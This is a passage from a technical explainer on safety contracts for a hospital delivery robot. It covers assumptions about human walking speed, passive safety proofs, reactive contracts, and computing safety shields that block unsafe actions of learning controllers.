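Designers who use a constant for the person's speed in this formula set it to 1.6 m/s. This is a conventional walking speed, and many people can exceed it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard on how far to place safeguards from a hazard, calls its approach speeds "time tested and proven in practical experience". But it leaves out running, jumping and falling, and it covers only safeguards that protect people aged 14 and over. In a hospital, it therefore wouldn't cover young children, patients who faint or staff who run to emergencies.

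As the assumption is written, it is unclear whether the 1.6 m/s limit applies to arms. This matters because the hospital's clause measures the distance to "any part of any person", so a nurse who stands still and throws out a hand could cause a violation. ISO's value for arms is 2.0 m/s, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment. The hospital should either apply the limit to every part of the body and raise it to 2.0 m/s, or apply it only to the trunk and add the length of an arm to the clearance.

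### Which movements to assume

The most cautious contract allows for every movement that is physically possible. If it assumes that people can move at a sprinter's 12 m/s, the robot needs 9.25 m of clear floor to travel at full speed. It can't move at all with anyone less than 2.8 m ahead, because a sprinter covers 2.4 m before the robot starts to brake. This assumption is almost never wrong, but it leaves patients waiting for their medicine and nurses end up carrying the medicine themselves.

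Most designers settle for movements that are reasonably foreseeable. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the company Mobileye, proposed a model of this kind for driverless cars in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For a car that follows another, RSS assumes that the one in front brakes no harder than some limit B. The car behind may be accelerating at up to a during its response time ρ, and after that it brakes at no less than b. If the rear car is travelling at v and the front car at w, the gap must be at least

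vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the required gap is 40.4 m. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the last term would disappear and the gap would be 65.4 m. The assumption saves 25 m of road per car, a large gain in dense traffic. But if the front car hits a fallen tree, the people in both cars bear the risk, even though the rear car followed the rule.

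IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving must consider in a range of traffic scenarios. It doesn't specify the numerical limits, so somebody still has to choose them.

A hospital could choose its limit by recording how fast people move in its corridors for a few weeks. If one person in a thousand exceeds the limit and the robot meets 200 people a day, the assumption fails about once every five days. Most of these failures are harmless, since few runners head straight for the robot, but the hospital should plan for them.

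A third option is to assume that people obey the rules. Drivers do this all the time. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer point out that a driver relies on cars in driveways to give way, and would otherwise have to slow down at every driveway. The equivalent in a hospital would be a ban on running. If somebody breaks the ban, the contract puts the fault on that person, who is also the one likely to get hurt. That seems fair for a reckless adult, but much less fair for a four-year-old who can't read the sign or a doctor who has to run when a patient's heart stops.

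Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer also require a contract's assumptions to be consistent and not circular. If the robot's contract assumes that porters will stop their beds for it, but the porters have learned that the robot stops for beds, each will wait for the other to brake.

Finally, the contract can rely on predictions. A model trained on recordings might estimate a 99% probability that a nurse reading a chart by the wall will stay there for the next second, and the robot can then pass her faster than a worst-case limit on her speed would allow. A simpler version still assumes a maximum speed for people but takes it from a probability distribution. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) suggests using a range of two standard deviations around the mean, which turns the guarantee into a probability of safety. If walking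 speeds followed a normal distribution with a mean of 1.1 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s, the limit would be 1.6 m/s, and about 2.3% of people would exceed it.

Small chances of failure add up over a robot's working life. If encounters are independent, an assumption that holds in 99.9% of them has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand encounters. Encounters often aren't independent. For example, a fire alarm makes everybody behave unusually at once. The risk falls mostly on people who differ from those in the recordings, such as visiting children if the hospital recorded only its staff.

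A measured limit is probably the best basis for the hospital's clearance clause. The robot can still use predictions to plan its route, where a wrong prediction delays it but injures nobody.

### At rest on contact

Without the extra 0.4 m, the clearance clause is what roboticists call passive safety, meaning the robot is never moving when a collision happens.

Mitsch and colleagues proved passive safety for a broad class of controllers. In their model, the robot and an obstacle make decisions over and over again. The obstacle may choose any direction and any speed up to a limit V. The robot may always brake, and if it is at rest it may stay there. It may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance from the obstacle is greater than

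v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

where A is its maximum acceleration and ε is the longest time between two decisions. With A = 0, this is the hospital's sum without the clearance. The terms in A matter when the robot is speeding up. Suppose it is travelling at 0.8 m/s and accelerating at 1.0 m/s² when a person appears. With the clearance included, it needs 1.95 m, whereas at a steady 0.8 m/s it would need 1.68 m.

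The proof rests on an invariant. While the robot is moving, its distance from the obstacle always exceeds v²/(2b) + Vv/b, the combined distance the two would travel if the robot immediately braked to a stop. Braking preserves this condition, and the test before each acceleration ensures that it will still hold at the next decision, when the robot can brake if it has to, so the condition never fails. Because the proof leaves the speeds and braking rates as symbols, it covers any values the hospital might choose. The theorem prover KeYmaera checked the proof.

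A robot with passive safety can still cause an accident by stopping in a bad place. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer give the example of a robot that drives in front of a train and stops there. In the hospital, the clause allows the robot to stop 0.4 m in front of a heavy bed that a porter is pushing, and the bed then hits the robot.

*Passive friendly safety* is a stronger guarantee that also leaves others room to stop. It adds τV + V²/(2b′) to the distance, where τ is the other party's reaction time and b′ is the braking they can manage. For a porter who walks at 1.6 m/s, takes 1.0 s to react and slows the bed at 0.8 m/s², the extra distance is 3.2 m. This replaces the 0.4 m, so the robot must start braking when the bed is 4.77 m away.

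This stronger guarantee needs more assumptions, because the designers have to know how quickly porters react and how well beds brake. It also ensures only that the porter can stop in time, so a porter who is looking at a phone may still hit the robot.

Under passive safety, a robot may have to stop in front of a nurse who is catching up with it from behind, which makes a collision harder to avoid. Mitsch and colleagues therefore define *passive orientation safety*, in which the robot is responsible only for people within its field of view. It must also be able to stop within the area it can see, in case somebody is standing just outside that area. Anyone who approaches from its blind side has to keep clear of it.

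### Who is at fault

Each of these guarantees concerns who is at fault for a collision rather than whether one can happen. Under passive safety, whoever was moving is at fault. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer show that the moment of impact is often not enough to decide fault. When one car hits another from behind, the driver behind may have fallen asleep or the car in front may have just cut in, and only the preceding seconds show which. A robot that must show it kept its contract therefore needs a log of what it saw and did.

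Some rules allow collisions in which nobody is at fault. For example, a rule might make each party responsible only for what was in front of it when it began its manoeuvre. If two robots side by side turn sharply towards each other and collide, both have followed the rule, because neither was in front of the other when they began to turn. The designers then have to change the rule. If every possible collision has exactly one guilty party, robots that all avoid being guilty will avoid every avoidable collision.

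That result doesn't carry over to a corridor full of people, who never agreed to the rules. When the robot hits the running doctor, the collision counts under the contract as a failure of the environment, because the assumption didn't hold. Engineers learn from this that the controller worked as designed and that the assumption was too narrow, but it doesn't make the doctor morally or legally to blame.

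### When people break the assumption

Under the tick-by-tick reading, an ordinary contract no longer protects anyone once one person breaks its assumption. If a doctor runs down the corridor at 9:40, the assumption remains broken from then on, so at 9:50 the robot can pass a nurse at 0.1 m without breaching the contract.

Phan-Minh (2021), in *Contract-based Design*, calls a contract in this state void and gives the example of a car park run by robot valets. The contract assumes that each valet can park and fetch cars at a certain speed, and guarantees customers a maximum wait. If one car gets a flat tyre and its valet becomes too slow, the contract allows all the other valets to stop working. Weakening the assumption to allow for flat tyres isn't a good remedy, because the guaranteed wait would have to be long enough for the slowest valet in the worst case.

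If the hospital tried to solve the problem by combining two contracts, it would still have no guarantee for a round in which people walk for ten minutes before somebody runs. One contract assumes that everybody walks, and guarantees that the robot keeps its clearance. The other assumes that somebody is running, and guarantees that the robot brakes and stays at rest. Each assumption describes a whole round, so this round satisfies neither.

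Phan-Minh's solution is a *reactive contract*, which covers changes of assumption during a run. It has four parts:

- a set of assumptions
- a set of guarantees
- the contingencies, which are the orders in which one assumption may give way to another
- the reactions, which match a guarantee to each assumption in each of those orders.

While an assumption holds, the agent must keep the matching guarantee. When a different assumption takes over, the agent must switch guarantees immediately. For the hospital robot, two pairs are enough:

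| While this holds | The robot must |
|---|---|
| Everyone is moving at 1.6 m/s or less | stay at least 0.4 m from people unless it is at rest |
| Somebody is moving faster than 1.6 m/s | start braking at 2.0 m/s² within 0.2 s, then stay at rest |

The robot has to be able to keep the new guarantee from the moment of the switch. It couldn't keep "Be at rest", since a robot travelling at 1.0 m/s can't stop instantly. The table's second guarantee depends only on the robot's own actions, so the robot can keep it whatever people do, as long as its brakes work.

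Phan-Minh also requires that no two assumptions can begin with the same state, so that it is always clear which one applies. Assumptions about speed can meet this condition, because at any instant either somebody is moving faster than 1.6 m/s or nobody is. "A visitor is approaching" and "a confused patient is approaching" would not meet it if the robot can't tell the two apart.

The contingencies are easy to get wrong. Suppose the hospital lists "walking" and "walking, then running" but omits "walking, then running, then walking again". Once the doctor slows to a walk, the round no longer matches any listed order, and the contract is void again. The list has to include every return to normal, as many times as it can happen.

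If the doctor who came round the corner 2.5 m away at 4.0 m/s runs straight on, she and the robot will collide whatever it does. Under the ordinary contract, the robot could keep driving and still be moving at 1.0 m/s when they collide. Under the reactive contract it must brake, which reduces its speed at impact to 0.36 m/s and its kinetic energy by 87%. But most of the impact comes from her own speed, so the speed at which they meet falls only from 5.0 to 4.36 m/s.

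### When the robot freezes

The hospital could avoid void contracts by assuming very little about people, but then the robot would hardly move. This is already a problem when the contract assumes that people move at up to 1.6 m/s. If somebody is standing beside the robot's path, only their own movement can close the gap, so a robot travelling at speed v needs a clearance of h(t + v/b) + c, which is 0.72 + 0.8v metres. It can pass a nurse standing 1.0 m from its path at no more than 0.35 m/s. If two visitors are chatting 0.6 m from its path, it can't pass at all, because either of them might suddenly step towards it. The robot complies with its contract by waiting for as long as they talk. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

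Mitsch and colleagues found the same effect in their formulas. The permitted speed can drop to zero if obstacles may move too fast, or if the robot reacts too slowly, accelerates too hard or brakes too weakly. Better hardware helps a little. With a reaction time of 0.1 s instead of 0.2 s, the hospital robot could move past the visitors at 0.05 m/s.

The alternative is to assume some cooperation, but no more than necessary. Nayak (2026), in *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, treats the controller and its environment as two players in a game. Designers usually assume that the environment may play against the controller, and this often leaves the controller with no winning strategy. Nayak therefore computes an assumption about the environment with three properties:

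- It is *sufficient*: if the environment respects it, the controller can meet its requirement.
- It is *implementable*: the controller can't force the environment to violate it. This rules out the robot whose siren makes people run.
- It is *permissive*: it allows every course of events in which the requirement is met.

The method works on a graph of situations, and in each situation one player moves next. For a safety clause, an algorithm finds all the situations from which the two players could still keep the clause by working together. It then marks every move by the environment that leads out of this set. The assumption is that the environment never makes a marked move.

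Suppose a person in the robot's way can either stand still or walk forwards. The robot needs 0.45 m to stop from full speed, so a gap of 0.85 m is enough if she stands still. Under the permissive assumption, she can move however she likes as long as she never takes a step that brings the gap below 0.85 m.

Logically, this is the weakest assumption the contract can make about her, but it demands a lot of her in practice. A robot relying on it could drive straight at a patient at full speed and leave her to stop in time. She would have to judge the distance correctly, and she would bear the risk if she didn't. A better assumption for the clearance clause is a speed limit that people keep to without thinking.

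Permissive assumptions are more attractive for the robot's task. No robot can guarantee a delivery if people may block its way forever, so Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer suggest asking how "nice" the environment has to be for the robot to reach its goal. In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance*, Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built a system in which the robot first adapts to the person and asks for help only if that fails. It chooses at random among the actions that could still lead to its goal, so it doesn't keep repeating one that the person is blocking. It also tracks how often the person acts against the cooperation it needs, and asks for that cooperation if the frequency exceeds a threshold. It always warns the person about moves that would make its task impossible.

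In the demonstration, a robot arm takes turns with a person to place blocks on a 3 × 3 grid. The robot's goal is to have at least four cells filled with no two filled cells adjacent, while the person might want a filled diagonal. Both can succeed if the robot builds around the person's diagonal. If the person keeps undoing the robot's progress, a display shows a request to remove a particular block.

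They also tested it in a cooking game, with a simulated human whose recipe the robot didn't know. When the two had the same recipe, the robot never needed to make a request. When their recipes differed but one soup could satisfy both, frequent requests raised the rate of joint success to as much as 95%. When no soup could satisfy both, they ended up taking turns, and with a threshold of 7%, each got its own recipe about half the time. Real people may be less obliging than the simulated cook, especially if a robot interrupts them often.

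In the hospital, the robot would first try to pass the two visitors on the other side of the corridor. If there was no room, it would ask them to step back. If they stood 1.0 m from its path, it could pass at 0.35 m/s.

The robot is guaranteed to finish its task only if people eventually do what it asks. A deaf patient may not hear the request, and a visitor may ignore it. The hospital should therefore use requests only to help with deliveries and never make the clearance clause depend on them. If somebody doesn't respond, the medicine arrives late, but the robot still keeps its distance.

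## Computing which actions keep the contract

A robot can satisfy the clearance clause now and already be certain to break it later, like the robot heading for a patient 0.8 m away. Enforcing a contract therefore requires knowing from which states the agent can still keep it, and which actions preserve that ability. If the model of the world is small enough, an algorithm can compute both exactly.

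### A game between the robot and its surroundings

A world model lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the states that may follow each action. An action can usually lead to several states, because the people nearby can move in different ways.

The algorithm treats the model as a two-player game. In each round the agent picks an action, and the environment then picks one of the outcomes that the assumption allows. The environment wins if play ever reaches a breach; otherwise the agent wins. A strategy that beats an opponent also works with nurses and visitors, who aren't trying to make the robot fail, as long as they stay within the assumption, and nobody has to estimate how likely each movement is.

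Both halves of the contract enter the computation, at different points. As *Shielded Analysis* (2026) describes it, the safety requirement determines which states count as unsafe at the start, and the assumption then limits the opponent's moves. The algorithm itself is short:

1. Start with the set of all states that are not in breach.
2. Remove every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome outside the set.
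3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

In symbols, let f(x, a) be the set of states that may follow action a in state x. Then

W₀ = all states not in breach

Wᵢ₊₁ = all x in Wᵢ for which some action a has f(x, a) ⊆ Wᵢ

The procedure has to stop, because a finite model has only finitely many states to remove. The states that remain are the safe set W, which game theorists call the winning region.

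The environment can force a breach from every state the algorithm removes. Suppose the algorithm removes a state in round 5. Whatever the agent does there, the environment has a reply that leads either to a breach or to a state removed in an earlier round. By continuing to reply this way, the environment forces a breach within five steps. The contract is therefore not realizable if the starting state lies outside the safe set.

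*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) does the same computation by collecting dangerous states instead of removing them. In its example, a delivery drone flies over a grid of city blocks in a wind that may push it sideways. A cell is dangerous if, whichever direction the drone chooses, the wind can carry it into a building or another dangerous cell. The running time is linear in the size of the graph of states and moves.

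### The corridor game

This version of the hospital corridor is small enough to solve by hand. The state has two parts. The gap g is the number of free cells between the robot and a person, not counting the 0.4 m clearance. The speed s is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. In each step the robot keeps its speed or changes it by 1. The gap then shrinks by the new speed, plus 1 if the person steps forward. A breach is a gap of 0 or less while the robot is moving.

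If the corridor is 10 cells long and any gap below 0 counts as 0, there are 11 × 3 = 33 states. Two of them are breaches (gap 0 at speed 1 and gap 0 at speed 2), so the algorithm starts with the other 31.

In the first round, the algorithm looks for states with no good action. A robot at speed 0 or 1 can always choose speed 0, and a robot at rest can't breach the clause, so the algorithm keeps all of those states. A robot at speed 2 can slow only to 1. If the person steps forward at the same time, the gap shrinks by 2. A gap of 3 becomes 1, which is enough, but a gap of 2 or 1 closes completely, so the algorithm removes those two states. The second round removes nothing, so the safe set has 29 states, and speed 2 is safe only at a gap of 3 or more.

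Choosing speed 2 takes more room than being at speed 2. During the step the gap can shrink by 3, and at least 3 cells must be left afterwards, so the robot needs a gap of 6. The same reasoning gives every permitted choice:

| Gap | Robot at rest may choose | Robot at speed 1 may choose | Robot at speed 2 may choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (breach) | (breach) |
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 | nothing safe |
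| 3–5 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 6–10 | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

By contrast, an enforcer that looks only one step ahead can allow a breach. The robot is at speed 1 with a gap of 5, and its controller proposes speed 2. In the worst case the gap falls to 2, which is not a breach, so the enforcer allows the action. In the next step the robot can slow only to 1, the person steps forward again, and the gap is 0 with the robot still moving. The enforcer should have blocked the acceleration at gap 5, but a one-step check detects the danger only at the next step, when the robot can no longer rule out a breach.

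A longer look-ahead can still be too short if the top speed increases. With a top speed of 3, the first round also removes speed 3 at gaps 1 to 3. The second removes it at gaps 4 and 5, because slowing from there can lead to states at speed 2 that were already removed. Speed 3 is safe at gaps of 6 or more, but choosing it safely requires a gap of at least 10. In general, speed s needs a gap of s(s + 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the speed, as a real braking distance does. The algorithm finds these limits without anyone choosing how far ahead to look.

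### Why the guarantee lasts for ever

Suppose the robot starts in the safe set W and people stay within the assumption. An enforcer lets an action a through in state x only if f(x, a) ⊆ W, meaning that every possible outcome is in W. Then the enforcer always has at least one action to let through, and no breach happens.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps.

- *Start.* The first state is in W by supposition.
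- *Step.* Suppose the state after n steps, x, is in W. The algorithm stopped without removing x, so x has at least one action whose outcomes all lie in W. The enforcer lets through only such actions. Whichever outcome follows, the state after n + 1 steps is in W too.

So every state the robot reaches is in W, and W contains no breaches because the algorithm left them out at the start.

This proof doesn't depend on the controller, which could be a partly trained neural network, a language model or a random number generator. The proof also shows that there is always a fallback action. In the corridor game, the fallback is to slow down by 1, or to stay at rest if already stopped.

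The proof does not cover a robot that is already outside W, a world model with errors in it, or a person who breaks the assumption. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) count the game as won as soon as the surroundings do something the model rules out. This fits the logic of contracts, since the agent then owes nothing, but it means the enforcer may allow any action. Alechina and Logan call this a "debatable choice" in their lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*.

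It is a bad one for a hospital. Könighofer and colleagues advise defining a fallback for states outside the safe set, such as braking or allowing only the safest action available. The software in Pranger and Könighofer's *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the second option, allowing the actions with the lowest risk if none meets the required level of safety.

### Shields that list and shields that correct

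A shield computed this way can go before or after the controller. A *pre-shield* looks up the current state and gives the controller a list of safe actions, such as "0 or 1" at gap 5 and speed 1. A *post-shield* checks the action the controller chooses, passes it on if it is safe and replaces it if it isn't.

A pre-shield leaves the final choice to the controller, which has more information about the task. But the controller must be able to accept a list of safe actions, and not every learning algorithm can. A post-shield works with any controller, including one that is already trained and can't be modified, but choosing the replacement action is difficult. It could be a fixed action such as braking, or the safe action closest to the one the controller chose. Neither is necessarily best in the long run, and Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric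 Safety Specifications*, call the choice an open problem.

Most of this research comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Errors made during training can hurt people just as badly as later ones, so a shield is useful from the first day. Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for several simulated worlds on an ordinary desktop computer:

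| World | What the shield prevents | Time to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | hitting walls, staying on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | hitting walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s |
| Car on a track of 480 × 480 pixels | hitting walls | 2 s |
| Hot-water tank | overflowing, running dry, switching the valve too often | under 1 s |

The shielded agents broke no rules, as the proof implies. Most of them also learned faster, which doesn't follow from the proof. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. In the Atari submarine game Seaquest, however, the shield made no difference to the score.

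When a post-shield replaces an agent's unsafe action during training, the designer must decide which action gets the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues tried two schemes, punishing the agent for the unsafe proposal and crediting the proposal with whatever the substitute earned. They also let some agents rank three actions, and the shield took the first safe one. On the larger grid, only the agent that ranked its actions and wasn't punished found the best route. Under either scheme, the final controller may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield must stay in place after training.

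By 2025, when Könighofer and colleagues reviewed the field, shields could handle models with billions of states. In one of their demonstrations, a drone delivers packages while a second drone tries to collide with it. Without a shield, the delivery drone learned to avoid collisions only after a great many of them. With a shield, it never collided and reached a similar reward in a fraction of the time. Pranger and Könighofer ran a similar demonstration in 2026 with an opponent that patrols a grid, and the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably.

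These are still grids and computer games. Könighofer and colleagues write that shielding has only recently reached robotics and autonomous driving.

### Blocking as little as possible

A shield that always orders the robot to stop is perfectly safe. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) proves this for software agents, where the equivalent is halting in every state, and calls the result "safe and useless". A good shield should also be *minimally restrictive*, meaning it blocks an action only if the environment could then force a breach.

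The shield computed from the safe set blocks an action only if some outcome of that action lies outside W, from where the environment can force a breach. At gap 5 and speed 1, for example, it blocks only speed 2.

Safety properties have a single most permissive shield, because a shield can combine the actions that different safe controllers would take. If one safe controller would slow down in some state and another would hold its speed, the shield can allow both actions, and the play stays in the safe set either way. This doesn't work for liveness properties. A controller that must deliver medicine can wait one minute first, or two, and still deliver it. But a shield that allowed every such plan would allow waiting each minute, so a controller could wait forever and never deliver the medicine.

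A minimally restrictive shield can still be very restrictive if the assumption is weak. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an obstacle that moves at most one cell per step. By the third step it could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of the grid in the experiments. This is the freezing robot problem again, and a better algorithm can't solve it.

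One response is to tolerate a small risk. The world model gives each outcome a probability, and the shield allows an action if the chance of a breach within some number of steps stays below a threshold ε, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues tested this with a drone among buildings, where the wind had a 5% chance of displacing it in each cell. With ε = 0, the drone took a long detour around the buildings and earned less reward. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05 over 20 steps, it flew between the buildings, keeping slightly farther from them than an unshielded drone would. It also learned faster than with no shield or with the zero-risk shield.

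However, checking each action against the threshold does not always keep the total risk within it. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that makes four decisions, each between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The contract allows a total risk of 10%. The shield allows the risky action each time because the agent could play safe from then on, so an agent that takes it all four times has a 34% chance of disaster. A shield can keep track of the risks already taken, but then it is harder to compute and blocks actions because of earlier risks that passed without harm. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares several designs (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is a world model with probabilities) and finds the same tension. One extension of the classical shield offers limited safety, and another remains overly conservative.

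For the clearance clause, the hospital is better off with a shield that allows no risk within the model.

### Clauses that depend on the past

In the corridor game, the state is just the present gap and speed. The clause about entering a patient's room depends on whether a nurse has given permission, so the game's state must also include the state of that clause's automaton (Waiting, Permitted, Inside or Bad). Reaching Bad counts as a breach, and the algorithm runs as before.

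The shield can block an action before the robot reaches the doorway. Suppose the robot is 3 cells from the doorway at speed 1 and its controller proposes speed 2. If the automaton is in Permitted, the shield allows it. If the automaton is in Waiting, the robot would be 1 cell from the doorway at speed 2 after that step, and even if it slowed to speed 1, it would enter the room on the next step. The nurse might press the button in the meantime, but the contract doesn't require her to, so the shield blocks the acceleration.

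Alshiekh and colleagues give a numerical example of the same effect, a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, people draw off up to 1, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for three seconds to limit wear. Combining the tank with the automaton for the valve rule gives a game of 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, a limit found in neither the overflow rule nor the wear rule. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres, enough to fill the tank from 94.

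Limits on acceleration also depend on the past. A robot that carries glass vials, or a frail patient in a powered chair, must not brake too abruptly, and its current position alone doesn't show how abruptly it is braking. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) defines speed as the difference between two successive positions (order 1), acceleration as the difference between two successive speeds (order 2), and jerk as the difference between two successive accelerations (order 3). Checking a limit of order k takes k + 1 successive positions. The paper proves that storing the last k is enough for a shield, because the action being checked supplies one more, and that some games require all k.

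Storing past positions slows the computation. With |S| positions and |A| actions, it takes time proportional to |S|ᵏ⁺¹ · |A| in the worst case. Cano and colleagues reduce this time by solving one order at a time. If a stretch of movement already ends in a loss under the speed limit, they don't need to examine its acceleration. On a simulated road of about 470 × 120 cells, with limits up to order 4, this took 19 seconds, compared with 48 for solving all orders at once. A textbook method hadn't finished after a minute. The gain depends on how much the lower orders rule out. In a case where they ruled out nothing, solving one order at a time took 3.9 seconds and solving all at once took 3.7.

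### Obstacles that appear on the way

A shield computed in advance is correct only for the obstacles its designers knew about, and hospital staff leave beds and trolleys in corridors throughout the day. Recomputing the shield whenever the robot sees a new trolley is slow, and computing one in advance for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible. Corsi and colleagues divide the square their simulated robot can see into 400 cells, any of which may hold an obstacle, which gives 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

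They solve this by computing a shield for each cell in advance. As the robot moves and detects obstacles, the program combines the shields for the occupied cells and keeps only the actions that all of them allow.

This intersection can contain dead ends, so it isn't yet a shield. Suppose that in some state the shield for a bed on the left allows only a right turn, while the shield for a trolley on the right allows only a left turn. Both shields are correct, but together they allow no action. The program therefore runs the removal algorithm again to remove such states and any others from which the agent can't avoid them. This run is quick because the first computation has already eliminated most of the moves.

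The robot also has to pass safely from one shield to the next. As it advances, it sees new obstacles, and its current state might lie outside the new shield's safe set. Corsi and colleagues ensure that the robot always has a safe action. They surround the visible square with an imaginary fence and treat the fence as an obstacle, so every shield keeps the robot within an area it has already seen. If the new shield has no safe action for the current state, the robot keeps using the old one, which still does.

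In the experiments, preparing the shields took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Combining them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing each shield from scratch. The robot hit nothing, but in some runs it got stuck.

Two problems must be solved before this method could be used in a hospital. The model robot makes a decision every 0.1 s, so an update that takes seconds arrives many steps late, and the robot would have to rely on its old shield until then. More seriously, the proof requires the obstacles to be stationary, because the old shield stays valid only if nothing has moved since the robot computed it. Among people, somebody may be about to step into the robot's view. In the corridor game, the robot would therefore have to act as though a person were always standing at the edge of its view, and with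 a view of 5 cells it could never choose speed 2.

### How the model grows

The removal algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the game, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable has 10 possible values, three variables give a thousand states and twelve give a trillion.

A realistic corridor, 20 m long and 2 m wide, has 4,000 possible positions when divided into 10 cm cells. With 16 headings and 11 speeds, the robot alone has 704,000 states. Adding one person, described only by position, brings the total to 2.8 billion, which is about what current tools can manage. A second person brings it to 11 trillion, so a hospital corridor at visiting time has far more states than those tools can handle.

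Long clauses add to the problem because, as Alechina and Logan point out, the size of the automaton for a safety clause can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Short clauses like the hospital's produce only a few automaton states, so the number of people is usually the greater obstacle for a robot.

Engineers have several ways to shrink the model:

- *Leave out what doesn't affect safety.* The shield needs neither the robot's destination nor the temperature of the medicine.
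- *Use relative positions.* The corridor game records the gap between robot and person and ignores where in the building they are.
- *Use larger cells.* The model must then include every outcome that could follow from any point in the cell, so a coarse grid makes the shield more cautious. Real motion is continuous, and for some robots a formula for the braking distance can replace the grid.
- *Write the specification in a restricted logic.* Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use a part of temporal logic called GR(1), for which the computation takes polynomial instead of doubly exponential time.

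Another way is to guess a controller and then check it. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports that large reasoning models now outperform the specialized tools at this kind of synthesis.

Somebody also has to build the model. Pranger and Könighofer give this as one of two reasons why few people who train agents use shields. The other is a lack of convenient software, which they have largely fixed with a library that adds a shield to a standard training program in a few lines of code. The library builds the model automatically only for its own grid worlds, and it can handle only small models because it still works through the states one by one.

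### When no controller can keep the contract

Suppose the corridor has a doorway from which people can emerge 2 cells in front of the robot. If the robot passes at speed 2, the game starts at gap 2 and speed 2, which is outside the safe set, so no amount of training or better programming can guarantee that the robot keeps the contract.

For every lost state, the algorithm also produces a *counter-strategy*, the sequence of responses with which the environment forces a breach. In this example, someone comes out of the doorway and takes one step forward. A nurse can judge whether that is likely without being able to read the formulas.

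The hospital then has four options, and each has a cost:

- *Weaken the clause.* It could let the robot enter the 0.4 m clearance at speed 1 and forbid it only at speed 2. The state at the doorway is then safe, but some people will have a slow robot very close to them.
- *Strengthen the assumption.* If people stop as soon as they see the robot, speed 2 is safe from a gap of 2. This moves the burden on to whoever comes through the door, including patients who don't see well.
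- *Slow the robot.* At speed 1, every gap of 1 or more is safe. Deliveries take longer, though only near doorways.
- *Improve the sensors.* A camera above the door could report people while they are still 3 cells away. It costs money, and the contract then depends on the camera working.

Slowing down near doors is the obvious choice here, since it asks nothing of the patients.

Georgescu and colleagues wrote a program that automatically weakens clauses when an assumption fails. Their example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which a running pump could ignite. No controller can keep both clauses if the water is high while methane is present, so the original contract assumes that this never happens. In the experiment, they deliberately broke this assumption. The program detected the violation, weakened the assumption to fit what had happened,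 and found that the contract was no longer realizable. It used the counter-strategy to find a weaker clause, which requires the pump to run when the water is high *and there is no methane*. Then it computed a new shield.

Agents with the repaired shield kept the contract in every test, and no agent with a fixed shield did. When the oxygen in Seaquest suddenly began to run out twice as fast, the success rate was 100% with the repaired shield and 0% with a shield computed from the original oxygen model.

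But "success" here means keeping the repaired clauses. While the methane lasts, the mine may flood, because the program's repair allows flooding in order to avoid an explosion. Most miners would probably accept that choice. In a hospital, when a doctor runs past, a program could just as logically repair the contract by shrinking the clearance, so the engineers should specify in advance which clauses it may weaken and exclude the clearance clause.

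## Enforcing a contract on a robot in motion

The corridor game had only 33 states because the gap and the speed were whole numbers. A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states, which no program can work through one by one.

In simple cases, a formula can replace the list. Suppose the hospital robot is moving at speed v towards one person in a straight corridor, with a gap of g metres between them. If it brakes at once and the person keeps walking at 1.6 m/s, it keeps its 0.4 m clearance as long as

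g ≥ 0.25v² + 0.8v + 0.4

These states and all those in which the robot is at rest make up the safe set. There is usually no such formula for a robot that can steer or has a jointed arm. Engineers would have to solve a partial differential equation to find the exact safe set, and Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) note in *VertexCBF* that this generally takes too long for real-time use. Engineers therefore use a smaller set that they can compute, which rules out some safe movements.

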